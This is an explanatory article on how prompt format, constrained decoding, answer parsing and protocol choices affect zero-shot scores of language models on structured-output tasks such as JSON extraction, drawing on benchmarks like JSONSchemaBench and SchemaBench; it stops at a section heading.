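# Zero-shot evaluation of language models on structured tasks, and how prompt format and answer parsing change the scores

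## What a structured task is and how a zero-shot test of it works

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Much of that text now goes to other software instead of people. For example, an accounting system records an invoice using the details a model extracted from it, and a shop's ordering system sends the kitchen an order that a model extracted from a customer's sentence. As Geng, Cooper and colleagues point out in *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), such software can't work with loosely worded prose and needs output that strictly follows a format. A structured task is one whose answer must have a fixed machine-readable form, such as a database query, a tool call (an instruction that makes another program run with given inputs), or an object in JSON, a plain-text notation that stores data as named fields between braces.

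Researchers test models on structured tasks to find out how much software can rely on the models. The scores depend on the model, how the prompt asks for the answer format, and how the scoring program reads the answer.

### An example

Suppose a museum posts this notice: "Ama Osei's lecture has moved from Tuesday to Thursday. Tickets cost 12 euros; students get in free." A calendar program needs four facts from it. Its developer describes the answer in a schema, a formal description of the fields, types and allowed values that an output must have:

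```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "speaker": {"type": "string"},
   "day": {"type": "string",
           "enum": ["Monday", "Tuesday", "Wednesday", "Thursday",
                    "Friday", "Saturday", "Sunday"]},
   "price_eur": {"type": "number",
                 "description": "Full ticket price in euros"},
   "students_free": {"type": "boolean"}},
 "required": ["speaker", "day", "price_eur", "students_free"],
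 "additionalProperties": false}
```

This schema is written in JSON Schema, which was first proposed in 2007 and is the usual language for the purpose. The keyword "properties" lists the fields, "type" sets the kind of data in each, and "description" explains a field in ordinary words. The keyword "enum" gives a closed list of allowed values, "required" lists the fields that must appear, and the last line forbids any field not listed under "properties". A separate program, called a validator, checks whether an object satisfies the schema.

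Here are three outputs that a model might return:

```
A  {"speaker": "Ama Osei", "day": "Thursday", "price_eur": 12, "students_free": true}
B  {"speaker": "Ama Osei", "day": "Tuesday", "price_eur": 12, "students_free": true}
C  {"speaker": "Ama Osei", "day": "Thursday", "price_eur": "12 euros", "students_free": true}
```

Output A is valid and correct. Output B is valid because Tuesday is an allowed day, but it is incorrect and would send people to the museum two days early. Output C is invalid because the price is text and the schema requires a number. A person reading C would see nothing wrong, but the calendar program would reject it. The program may also find no valid JSON, because the model omits a closing brace or answers with a conversational sentence.

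B is the dangerous output because nothing alerts the program to the error. When C arrives, the program can tell that something has gone wrong and ask again. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues, 2026) sorts every output of a pizza-ordering parser into one of four groups: correct, silently wrong, unparseable, or refused. Their Qwen3.5-0.8B model, writing orders as JSON, got 81.6% of 1,357 human-written orders exactly right. It got 14.9% silently wrong, refused 3.2%, and produced unparseable output for 0.3%, so about four in five of its failures were silent. The four groups apply to any model, but these proportions come from a very small model trained for the job and will not carry over to the large general models of late 2026.

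### Zero-shot and few-shot

In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains instructions but no worked examples of the task. A few-shot test adds a few worked examples. This usage comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Brown and colleagues typically gave the model 10 to 100 examples in the few-shot setting and one in the one-shot setting. The examples are only text in the prompt and don't change the model itself. Some earlier writers had called any test without further training "zero-shot", even if the prompt contained examples, and Brown and colleagues narrowed the term to avoid confusion.

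On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues also acknowledged that the zero-shot setting can be "unfairly hard", because instructions alone may leave the wanted format unclear. For example, a request for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash may not make clear which columns the table should have or what belongs in it.

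A schema answers most of those questions without an example. A zero-shot prompt for the museum notice may therefore contain an instruction ("Extract the event from this notice"), the notice, the full schema, the list of allowed days, and a note that the price means the full price. It may not contain another notice with its object already filled in. Evidence suggests that leaving out such examples does little harm, at least on reasoning problems. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, found that examples helped models keep to the expected pattern but did little for their reasoning, and ran their remaining experiments zero-shot.

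### The steps of a test

A test has five steps, and the software that runs them is called an evaluation harness. In a typical case, *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data from texts, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. The researchers work at JigsawStack, a company that sells AI services.

The harness assembles a prompt from the source text, a question and the schema, and the model then generates its answer. Singh and colleagues had the models choose the most likely next token (a short chunk of text) at each step, which removes most of the randomness, and capped the answer at 2,048 tokens.

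Next, a parser, which is a program or sometimes a second model, extracts the final answer from the model's response. This can be difficult because models often wrap their JSON in formatting marks or put a sentence in front of it. The parser in *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, first looks for JSON inside a marked code block, then tries the whole response, and finally tries everything from the first opening brace to the last closing one. A stricter parser would fail on some answers that this one can parse.

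In the fourth step, a validator checks the parsed object against the schema. The result, schema validity, is a yes or a no and does not depend on whether the contents are correct. Output C fails this check.

The harness then compares the object with a reference answer, field by field. Singh and colleagues calculate value accuracy by dividing the number of fields whose contents match the reference exactly by the number of fields in the reference. Output A scores 4/4 and output B 3/4. Output C scores zero, even though three of its four fields match, because under their rule an answer that fails parsing or validation gets no credit. Exact matching can also penalize differences in wording. In their worked example, the reference gives a film director's nationality as "American", the model returns "United States", and the field counts as wrong.

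### Asking, JSON mode and constrained decoding

The simplest way to get structured output is to ask for it in the prompt. How well this works depends on the model and the schema. Geng and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, for objects that fit real-world schemas, with two worked examples in each prompt. Its output was valid for 90% of a set of schemas for function calls, but for only 13% of a set in which each schema had between 100 and 500 fields. Large recent models do far better on simple formats. On one task of *EHR-Bench*, GPT-5.6-sol gave decodable JSON in all 872 of its answers and Claude Opus 5 in 858. But a guest post on the site of vLLM, an engine for running language models, explains that even a prompt with examples cannot guarantee valid JSON, because the model draws its output from a probability distribution.

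JSON mode is a setting offered by model providers that is meant to produce valid JSON without enforcing a particular schema. With JSON mode on, a model might answer the museum question with an object that has the fields "who" and "when", which is valid JSON but useless to a calendar program that expects "speaker" and "day". According to OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, the developer must also tell the model in the prompt to produce JSON, or it may emit blank space until it reaches the token limit.

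Constrained decoding enforces the schema itself. It works on tokens, the units in which a model writes. A token may be a common word, a piece of a rarer one, a brace or a quotation mark, and all of them come from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. The serving software picks one token, appends it, and the cycle repeats. Constrained decoding steps in just before the pick. A program tracks how far the output has got, works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and scales up the rest so that they again add up to 1. In the notation of Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, slightly shortened:

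$$q_t(v) = \frac{p_t(v)\,\mathbf{1}[v \in V_t]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{u \in V_t} p_t(u)$$

Here p_t(v) is the model's own probability for token v at step t, and V_t is the set of allowed tokens. The indicator **1**[…] equals 1 if v is in that set and 0 otherwise. Z_t is the total probability the model put on allowed tokens, and q_t(v) is the new probability.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model has just written the field name "price_eur" and a colon. It gives probability 0.5 to the token 12, 0.4 to a quotation mark (the first step towards "12 euros") and 0.1 to the token 15. The schema requires a number, so the mask removes the quotation mark. Z_t is then 0.6, and the probability of 12 rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, while that of 15 rises to about 0.17. Output C can no longer occur. For the field "day", suppose the model gives 0.6 to Tuesday and 0.4 to Thursday. Both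 are allowed, so the mask removes neither, and the model will still most likely produce output B.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how the company's software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that can describe nested structures. The software checks the grammar after every token because the set of allowed next tokens keeps changing. For example, an opening brace is allowed at the start of an object but not in the middle of a field name. On OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, a GPT-4o model scored 93% with training alone and 100% when the software also limited it to allowed tokens.

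That 100% does not cover every case. A model may refuse a request or hit its length limit halfway through an object. The engine must also support the schema. When Geng and colleagues tested OpenAI's service, it accepted only 9% of the schemas with 100 to 500 fields, though its output was valid for every schema it accepted. A constraint can also cause errors. If the museum's notice had left out the price, the schema above would still have required a number, and the model would have had to make one up. OpenAI warns about inputs that do not fit the schema, and its guide shows how to let a field hold an empty value, "null".

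*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that masking does not, in general, give valid outputs the same relative probabilities as they have in the unconstrained model. Suppose a model can open its answer in two ways, both allowed. It chooses the first with probability 0.6 but, without masking, then finishes validly only 10% of the time. It chooses the second with probability 0.4 and always finishes validly. The second opening therefore accounts for 0.40 out of 0.46, or 87%, of the unconstrained model's valid answers. Under masking, the model still chooses the first opening 60% of the time, and the mask then forces a valid ending. It is disputed whether effects like this lower accuracy in practice. The experiments in *The Format Tax* (2026) trace most of the loss to the request for a format alone, while those in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) trace it mainly to the constraint.

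### Parse rate and the strict score

Without a constraint, some answers will be unreadable, and the tester has to decide what to do with them. The parse rate is the share of outputs from which the parser can extract an answer. If an unreadable answer counts as wrong, then

strict score = parse rate × accuracy among parsed outputs.

Say a model answers 100 questions, the parser can read 90 of the answers, and 81 of those are right. The parse rate is 90/100 and the accuracy among parsed answers is 81/90, so their product is 81/100. A tester who counts the ten unreadable answers as wrong reports 81%, while a tester who drops them reports 90%. A second model that gives 100 readable answers, 85 of them right, scores 85% either way, so it beats the first model under the first rule and loses to it under the second. Published benchmarks differ in which rule they use.

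The gap can be much wider than nine points. On the same *EHR-Bench* task, MiniMax-M3 gave decodable JSON in only 298 of 872 answers, a parse rate of 34.17%. Answers that could not be decoded earned no credit for their verdicts, so the model could score at most 34.17% on verdicts. A looser parser, which searched the raw text for the verdict and ignored the broken JSON around it, found a verdict in all 872 answers, and 611 (70.07%) matched the reference.

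The identity can also be used to break down a published score. In the text portion of their benchmark, Singh and colleagues report a value accuracy of 0.830 for GLM-4.7 and 0.693 for GPT-OSS-20B, a gap of almost 14 points. The shares of outputs that parsed and satisfied the schema were 0.972 and 0.858. Dividing each model's value accuracy by its share of valid outputs gives an accuracy among valid outputs of about 0.85 for GLM-4.7 and 0.81 for GPT-OSS-20B, a gap of less than five points. Roughly two thirds of the original gap is therefore due to format, assuming GPT-OSS-20B's invalid answers would have been about as accurate as its valid ones. We can't check that assumption from the scores alone, and the model may well have broken the format most often on the hardest records.

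## What a zero-shot protocol has to specify

A tester makes about a dozen decisions before a model gets its first question, including whether an unreadable answer counts as wrong. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) calls the full set of these procedures the evaluation protocol. In its guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the protocol covers which questions to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its output.

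Two evaluations can both be called "zero-shot" and follow quite different protocols. For example, the published score for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, was 65%, but the research group Epoch AI got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings but cannot tell which ones, because evaluators often publish scores without the prompt or the temperature.

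### From GPT-3 to step-by-step prompts

The GPT-3 paper's 2020 definition of zero-shot rules out worked examples but leaves everything else open. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed how much the rest could matter. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question made the model write out its reasoning before answering. This raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 10.4% to 40.7%. Neither prompt contained an example, so both scores are zero-shot.

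Written reasoning made the answer harder to extract, because it could appear anywhere in a paragraph. Kojima and colleagues therefore prompted the model a second time with the question, its reasoning, and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and took the answer from what it wrote next. Nguyen and colleagues use a later version of this method, in which a larger model, Qwen3-32B, extracts the answer from a smaller model's free-form reasoning and returns it as plain text or JSON.

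### The choices

Here is a complete zero-shot protocol for the museum notice. Every entry has alternatives, and swapping one entry for another can change the score.

| Choice | Entry for the museum test |
|---|---|
| Task wording | "Extract the event from this notice." |
| Format wording | "Reply with one JSON object that fits the schema and nothing else." |
| Place of the schema | In the prompt, after the notice |
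| Chat template | The one the model's developer supplies |
| Reasoning | No hidden reasoning and no reasoning field |
| Token limit | 2,048 |
| Temperature | 0 |
| Decoding mode | Unconstrained |
| Parser | Accepts JSON alone or inside one code block |
| Retries | Only after network errors |
| Metric | Value accuracy, with zero for an unreadable or invalid answer |

The effects of task wording and format wording are hard to separate because experiments often vary both together. Nguyen and colleagues wrote three versions of each and combined them. In their Last Letter task, the model gets four names and must return their last letters as a string. Qwen3-4B averaged 32.1% across the prompts with a standard deviation of 26.2 points, so some wordings must have done far better than others. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 81.6% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

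A tester can paste the schema into the prompt or pass it through the provider's tool-calling feature, in which case the provider's software determines how the schema is presented to the model. A user's post, *Why Does Function Calling Lower Model Accuracy on Berkeley Leaderboard?*, compared the two routes on a public ranking of tool-calling ability. GPT-4-1106-Preview scored 85.65 with the tools described in a system prompt and 79.65 with the function-calling feature. The model dates from 2023 and the post doesn't explain the gap, so the result shows that the choice can matter but not which route is better today. Schema length also matters. The hardest schemas in Geng and colleagues' benchmark need roughly 10,000 tokens of context, according to *JSONSchema Bench*, the instructions for running it in a common evaluation harness. A tester with too little memory can shorten the context, but this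 cuts off part of the schema and lowers the score.

The chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. Developers train each chat model on a particular template, and a harness has to reproduce it. In the *JSONSchema Bench* instructions, the template is a command-line option, so a tester who forgets it sends plain text to a model trained on markers. NAAIMES lists a wrongly configured template among the faults that can degrade a model without showing in the average score. It recommends running a small trial set first and comparing the result with the developer's published figures.

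Reasoning can happen in hidden text before the answer, in visible prose, or in a reasoning field, a text field placed before the answer field in the JSON object. More reasoning usually helps, but not always. When Nguyen and colleagues forced answers to open with "Let's think step by step", most models improved on GSM8K and on competition maths, but Qwen3.5-4B lost 6.6 points on the competition problems. Reasoning may also use up the token limit. If the output is cut off before the last closing brace, a strict scorer gives it no credit. A sensible limit depends on the task. Nguyen and colleagues allowed 600 tokens of reasoning on the easier tasks and 12,800 on the competition problems.

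Temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token. At 0 the model takes the most likely token, and at 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. In the earlier invented example, the model gives 0.6 to Tuesday and 0.4 to Thursday, the correct day. It gets the day wrong every time at temperature 0 and right 40% of the time at temperature 1. If the probabilities were reversed, moving from 0 to 1 would cut the score on this field from 100% to 60%. NAAIMES points out that even at temperature 0, outputs still vary between runs for other reasons, such as the way providers batch requests.

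Decoding mode changes what the test measures. Geng and colleagues built their schemas mainly to test constrained-decoding engines, but the same schemas can test whether a model follows a schema unaided. How much decoding mode changes the scores depends on the parser. When Nguyen and colleagues asked for GSM8K answers in JSON, Gemma2-9B scored 0% without a constraint and 86.7% with one that enforced the format and required a non-negative whole number. Their parser rejected JSON that was inside a code block or followed free text, because neither matches the requested format. Both problems were common among their failed outputs. The more forgiving parser in *EHR-Bench* would have read many of these answers, which would probably have narrowed the gap between the two modes.

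Retries can hide format errors. In the earlier example, 90% of the model's answers parsed and 90% of those were right, for a strict score of 81%. If the tester retries each unreadable answer once, and the retries parse and are right at the same rates, the parse rate rises to 99% and the strict score to 89%. At temperature 0 the same retry would do little, since the model would mostly produce the same broken text again.

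The metric determines which errors count. *JSONSchema Bench* has two pass/fail metrics, whether the output is valid JSON and whether it complies with the schema, and the museum object with the wrong day passes both.

### Zero-shot prompts that are not quite zero-shot

A prompt with no worked examples can still carry what examples would have taught, most commonly because its wording was tuned on labelled questions. Suppose a tester tries 20 wordings on 100 labelled questions and reports the best score, and every wording has a true accuracy of 70%. Each measured score has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so if the errors were independent, the best score would be expected to be near 79%. In practice, the wordings are tested on the same questions, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller, but the best score still overstates the wording's accuracy.

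NAAIMES counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in the field and recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets. Testers look at two to five questions by hand, then, as a rule of thumb, tune on 70–80% of the questions and compute the final score on the remaining 20–30%. The smaller final set makes the score less precise. With 100 questions, it may hold only 25, and a score of 70% on 25 questions has a standard error of about 9 points. Even with a clean split, the tuned prompt draws on labelled data, which a developer starting a new task may not have, so its score is weak evidence of what that developer will get.

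The schema can also guide the model, through sample values and lists of allowed values as well as field names and descriptions. JSON Schema has an "examples" keyword for sample values. If the museum's developer adds 12.5 as a sample price, the model learns that a price is a number with a decimal point and no currency sign, which is much of what a worked example would have shown it. A list of allowed values can reveal more. If the developer builds the list of days from the test answers, and only Tuesday and Thursday occur there, a model that guesses will be right about half the time.

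Nguyen and colleagues measured a legitimate version of this effect. On Last Letter, they let Llama3-8B reason freely and then write its answer as JSON. It scored 53.6% both without a constraint and with one that enforced only the format. Also requiring exactly four letters raised the score to 71.0%. This requirement did not leak information about the answer, because the question gives four names and so already implies four letters. But the extra 17 points came from the researchers' knowledge of the answer's length, which they wrote into the constraint, and anyone reporting benchmark results obtained this way should disclose it.

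Training is harder to see because it doesn't appear in the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues' pizza-ordering model needed no examples in its prompt because its makers had trained it on the task. The same problem arises, to a lesser degree, when a benchmark tests large general models in a format that appeared in their training data. NAAIMES warns that training on a benchmark's contents or formats can raise scores above what the model would get on unseen data, and suggests keeping questions or answers private. Keeping them private protects the contents better than the format. For instance, Nguyen and colleagues built an eight-name version of Last Letter after every model they tested had been released, so no model can have memorised the answers, but they kept the old question layout.

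Worked examples in a prompt are sometimes easy to miss. The sample command in *JSONSchema Bench* doesn't set the number of examples, and its only reference to them is an option that formats them as chat turns, so a reader could take it for a zero-shot run. But the table of expected results lists the number of examples as 2.

### Whether to leave the examples out

One argument for zero-shot testing is that it matches how people use current models. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, uses instructions without examples because this suits models trained to follow instructions and to chat. Testers also don't have to pick examples, a choice that would affect the score. Zero-shot prompts may be the only option for long problems, and Nguyen and colleagues call examples impractical for competition maths.

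One objection to zero-shot evaluation is that examples teach the format along with the task. Without them, a test measures both whether the model can solve the problem and whether it can work out the expected answer format from the instructions. A model that solves the problem but gets the format wrong receives the same zero as a model that can't solve it.

Nguyen and colleagues' comparison makes it possible to separate the two. They ran six Qwen models on Last Letter with zero, one and four examples. They extracted answers from freeform text either with a string match, which requires the expected pattern, or with Qwen3-32B, which does not. They also tested answers written as JSON under a constraint on format and answer length. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, first with no examples and then with four.

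| Model | Freeform, string match | Freeform, second model extracts | Constrained JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.6 → 55.0 | 60.7 → 56.7 | 45.4 → 39.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1 → 75.5 | 57.5 → 76.4 | 41.9 → 27.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.8 → 72.7 | 69.4 → 73.9 | 78.4 → 77.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.4 → 58.7 | 62.9 → 60.1 | 69.1 → 63.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.6 → 82.0 | 84.1 → 83.4 | 71.6 → 63.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.9 → 87.8 | 86.8 → 88.7 | 77.0 → 82.1 |

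The examples mainly taught the models to put the answer where string matching would find it. With string matching, three of the six models gain more than 20 points from the examples. When a second model extracts the answers instead, three models improve, three get slightly worse, and only Qwen3-4B moves by more than five points. Without examples, scores from string matching average 17 points lower than scores from the second model's extraction, and with four examples the gap is just over one point.

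So the conclusion that examples do little for reasoning holds for five of the six models. The exception is Qwen3-4B, whose 19-point gain remains when the parser changes. The paper does not explain this gain.

The constrained JSON column is the closest to a structured task, and in that column examples lowered the average score for five of the six models. I would not conclude much from this, because the scores vary widely from prompt to prompt, with standard deviations above 25 points for several models.

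The paper also reports two zero-shot scores for Qwen3-1.7B with constrained JSON on this task, 45.4% here and 9.8% in its main comparison. Some of the figures in the comparison of examples come from an earlier paper by the same group, so the prompts or settings probably differed. Neither score represents the model's performance unless its protocol is also given.

All six models are small, and examples hardly changed the scores of the two strongest under either method of extracting freeform answers. This suggests that the large models of late 2026 would gain little from examples when the format is simple. That isn't a safe rule, though, since MiniMax-M3 had a parse rate of only 34% on *EHR-Bench*. A tester who wants to measure problem-solving can stay zero-shot and use a forgiving parser. A tester who relies on instructions alone to convey the format should publish the parse rate next to the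 score.

For fairness between models, NAAIMES recommends always using the same scoring rules for every model, though prompts and settings can differ. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model can do. When the aim is to compare prompts, the tester should keep everything else the same.

### A protocol read line by line

The open-source lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI, stores each test as a short text file. Its tutorial, *Your First Task*, includes a complete GSM8K file that illustrates how much a short protocol leaves to defaults.

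The file begins with the task name, the dataset and the split to use, which is test. The next line builds the prompt from the word "Question:", the question, a line break and the word "Answer:". The prompt has no instructions about reasoning or answer format. Another line takes the reference answer from the dataset's answer column. The generation settings turn off random sampling and stop the model at the first blank line. The metric is exact match, averaged over all questions, and the file ends with a version number.

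The test is zero-shot because the file doesn't specify a number of examples, and the default in lm-evaluation-harness' *Task Configuration Reference* is 0. The same reference gives defaults of one run per question, no opening instruction and no answer filters, the harness's term for parsing steps. The file sets no token limit, and the chat template is chosen on the command line.

Two of these lines would sharply lower a modern chat model's score. One stops generation at a blank line, but such a model often writes a paragraph of working, leaves a blank line and then gives the result, so the harness would cut it off before the result. The other uses GSM8K's answer column as the reference answer. That column contains a full worked solution with the final number at the end. Without a filter, exact match accepts only the whole solution, word for word, so a correct answer of "72" scores zero. The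 file would still run and produce a score, but the tutorial is meant to teach the file's syntax, and a serious GSM8K test adds a filter that extracts the final number.

Version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis's protocol is much fuller. By default, it sets the temperature to 0.6 for models that reason before answering and 0 for other models, unless the developer recommends another value. Reasoning models get the maximum output tokens their developers allow, and other models get up to 16,384. The software retries failed requests up to 30 times, and staff then review any questions still unanswered. The usual metric is the share of questions a model gets right on its first attempt, averaged over repeats where a test has them.

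One of the company's principles is to test every model under identical conditions, including temperature. Its exceptions for developers' recommendations and token limits depart from this principle, but reasonably, since a fixed low token limit would disadvantage models that reason at length.

The general settings leave several entries of the museum table blank. They do not specify the system prompt, the reasoning effort, the decoding mode, what happens to an answer that hits the token limit, or whether an unreadable answer is retried, as a failed request is. Some of the separate tests fill some of these gaps. For example, the HLE-Diamond exam uses its makers' official system prompt, and a test on long PDF documents scores errors and missing attempts as zero.

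### Reporting guidance

Standards bodies have only recently taken this up. On January 30, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests, and asked for comments until March 31. The draft covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

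NAAIMES's guide followed in July 2026 and builds on the draft. NAAIMES asks testers to keep full logs of inputs and outputs, and to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, the prompt templates, the generation settings and the scoring configuration. If testers adjust a prompt, they should note each change, the reason for it and its effect. The provider matters because two companies can get materially different results from the same model if they serve it with different context lengths or store its numbers at different precision.

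The guide also asks for a measure of uncertainty with every result. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 benchmark articles that found only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the sample run in *JSONSchema Bench*, Llama-3.2-1B produced output that fitted the schema for 2 of 10 questions, a score of 20% with a standard error of 13 points, so its true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from near zero to about 46%. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, uses data from 22 models on three benchmarks and finds that a more elaborate statistical model often quantifies uncertainty better than current techniques do.

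The guidance is incomplete for structured tasks. NAAIMES's list of generation settings covers sampling, reasoning effort, provider and safeguards, but not constrained decoding, and the guide leaves tests of tool-using agents to other documents. The most direct advice is in the manual for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation harness. Its section *Structured Output* warns that supplying a JSON schema has unknown effects on task performance. It advises testers to try the feature as they would any other change to the protocol, and to keep it only if they are confident that it improved the results.

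## Whether success means valid output or correct values

The metric in the last row of the museum protocol is value accuracy, with a score of zero for an unreadable or invalid answer. This rule is a compromise between two views of what to measure. Some testers treat schema-following as a separate skill, because software can't use an answer that breaks the schema. Others think models almost always produce valid output and that only the correctness of the values is worth measuring.

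### The case for measuring validity

A program can check the validity of every output in live use without a reference answer, so a developer can guarantee validity. It can't check values this way, because a program that already had the correct values wouldn't need the model. In JSON Schema's *dottxt case study*, .txt, a company that sells software for structured generation, estimates that a model asked for JSON might return valid JSON 95% of the time, and warns that the other 5% can stop a data pipeline. If a process makes ten model calls in a row, each with a 95% chance of valid output, only about 60% of runs finish without a format error.

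If success requires both valid output and correct values, a right answer in a broken format counts as wrong. The main measure in *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), a study of small models, is "output accuracy", which multiplies task accuracy (whether the answer is right, whatever its format) by validity. This gives the share of answers that are both right and valid if the tester multiplies the two scores for each answer and then averages, but multiplying the two averages instead can mislead. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right and 80 are valid. The product of the averages is 64%, but the share that are both right and valid could be anything from 60% to 80%, depending on how often the model breaks the format on the same questions it gets wrong.

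### JSONSchemaBench

Geng and colleagues' main experiment measures only validity. Their 9,558 schemas come mostly from working software, with about 60% from public GitHub repositories. The rest come from a public catalogue called the JSON Schema Store or describe function calls, settings for Kubernetes (a system that runs programs across many servers), event records for the analytics firm Snowplow, or resources at the Washington Post. Geng and colleagues sorted the GitHub schemas by size: trivial (under 10 fields), easy (10–30), medium (30–100), hard (100–500) and ultra (over 500). The museum schema, with four fields, would count as trivial. The experiments left out the trivial group as too easy and the ultra group as too hard.

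The benchmark has three measures. Declared coverage is the share of schemas that a constrained-decoding engine accepts without crashing. Empirical coverage is the share for which the model, running under that engine, produced a valid object. The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, and it estimates how far a developer can trust an engine that has accepted a schema. Ideally, the researchers would measure whether an engine allows every valid object and blocks every invalid one, but a schema can have infinitely many valid objects, so they tested one output per schema.

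Each prompt contained two worked examples, so the experiment was not zero-shot. The four open-source engines ran Llama-3.2-1B, while OpenAI and Google's Gemini service ran their own models, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. An engine failed a schema if it took more than 40 seconds to prepare the constraint or more than 40 seconds to generate the object. The table gives declared coverage, empirical coverage and compliance rate as percentages.

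| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, medium | GitHub, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100 / 90 / 90 | 100 / 38 / 38 | 100 / 13 / 13 |
| Guidance | 98 / 96 / 98 | 79 / 69 / 87 | 60 / 41 / 69 |
| Llamacpp | 98 / 95 / 97 | 77 / 57 / 74 | 61 / 39 / 63 |
| Outlines | 99 / 95 / 96 | 72 / 29 / 40 | 47 / 3 / 6 |
| XGrammar | 100 / 93 / 93 | 79 / 52 / 66 | 69 / 28 / 41 |
| OpenAI | 89 / 89 / 100 | 13 / 12 / 92 | 9 / 9 / 100 |
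| Gemini | 86 / 86 / 100 | under 1% accepted | under 1% accepted |

The engines hardly differ on simple function calls. On the hard schemas, Guidance, the best engine, produced a valid object for only 41%, and Outlines did worse than the unconstrained model, mainly because it ran out of time. Guidance had the highest empirical coverage on six of the eight sets. The benchmark's makers had a stake in the result, since its code is hosted under the same GitHub account as Guidance.

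The compliance rate is misleading on its own, since OpenAI's 100% on the hard schemas covers only the few it accepted. Geng and colleagues interpret the low acceptance as a cautious strategy of supporting only the features OpenAI can enforce reliably. A developer may well prefer that to an engine that accepts a schema and then produces output that violates it, because a rejection shows up during development.

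A second test used the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which has 45 categories of small cases, each with objects marked valid or invalid. An engine passes a case if it can produce every valid object and blocks every invalid one. XGrammar let through at least one invalid object in 38 categories, compared with 1 for Guidance. Guidance failed to process at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with 3 for XGrammar. XGrammar's permissive approach can still give valid output if the model follows the schema, but it doesn't guarantee it.

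### Schema-following as a separate skill

Constrained decoding hides what the model can do unaided. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, tested this directly. They collected 108,528 schema files from GitHub and the JSON Schema Store, filtered them to about 40,000, and kept 3,746 for testing. Their benchmark, SchemaBench, has three tasks that involve only a schema:

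- Complex Schema: write any object that satisfies a long schema.
- Custom Formats: follow an instruction written in a field's description, such as encoding the words "penguin dog cat" in base64, a way of writing data as plain letters and digits.
- Escape Translation: copy a string full of quotation marks and backslashes into a field. JSON requires a backslash before each of these characters, and one mistake makes the whole object unreadable.

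GPT-4o scored 84.5%, 61.6% and 37.1% on the three tasks, an average of 61.1%. Qwen-2.5 7B averaged 42.4% and Llama-3.1 8B 36.5%. GPT-4o still produced unparseable text in 8% of cases on a subset of the benchmark. Adding XGrammar to Llama-3.1 8B lowered its average to 7.65%, because the engine rejected most of the schemas as unsupported.

The strongest evidence that following schemas is a separate skill comes from an experiment in which Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 8B by reinforcement learning. A validator gave the model partial credit for partly valid objects. Its average score rose from 36.5% to 79.7%, well above that of the larger GPT-4o, although GPT-4o still scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (86.2% to 70.7%). The training and test schemas came from the same collection, which probably helped the smaller model.

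Two of the three tasks also check contents, so an object with a wrong base64 string fails even if it is otherwise valid. In these tasks the schema's descriptions are instructions, and following the schema means getting a value right. This blurs the distinction between valid output and correct values.

A benchmark can also test structure far more loosely. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *StructEval*, gave models 2,035 zero-shot tasks in 18 formats, from JSON and CSV tables to web pages and diagrams. For text formats the score is

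score = 0.2 × syntax + 0.8 × keywords,

where syntax is 1 if the output parses and 0 if it doesn't, and keywords is the share of expected elements that the output contains. One task asks for the metadata of an invented scientific article, and its keywords are places in the object, such as the name of the first author. The contents are the model's own invention, so there is nothing to get wrong. For formats that a program turns into a picture, 70% of the score comes from a second model, which looks at the picture and answers questions about it.

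If a tester scored the museum notice this way, with the four field names as keywords, outputs A, B and C would all get full marks. Output C would get them even though its price has the wrong type, because it parses and contains all four fields.

GPT-4o had the highest average, 76.0%, and Qwen3-4B was the best open model with 67.0%. Most models scored above 90% on producing JSON, CSV, HTML and YAML. They did badly on rarer formats, and the open models averaged 8.6% on TOML, a format for settings files. These models are now old, but even in 2025, testing plain JSON did little to distinguish between models, and testing formats that appear less often in training data was more useful.

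### Sending the errors back

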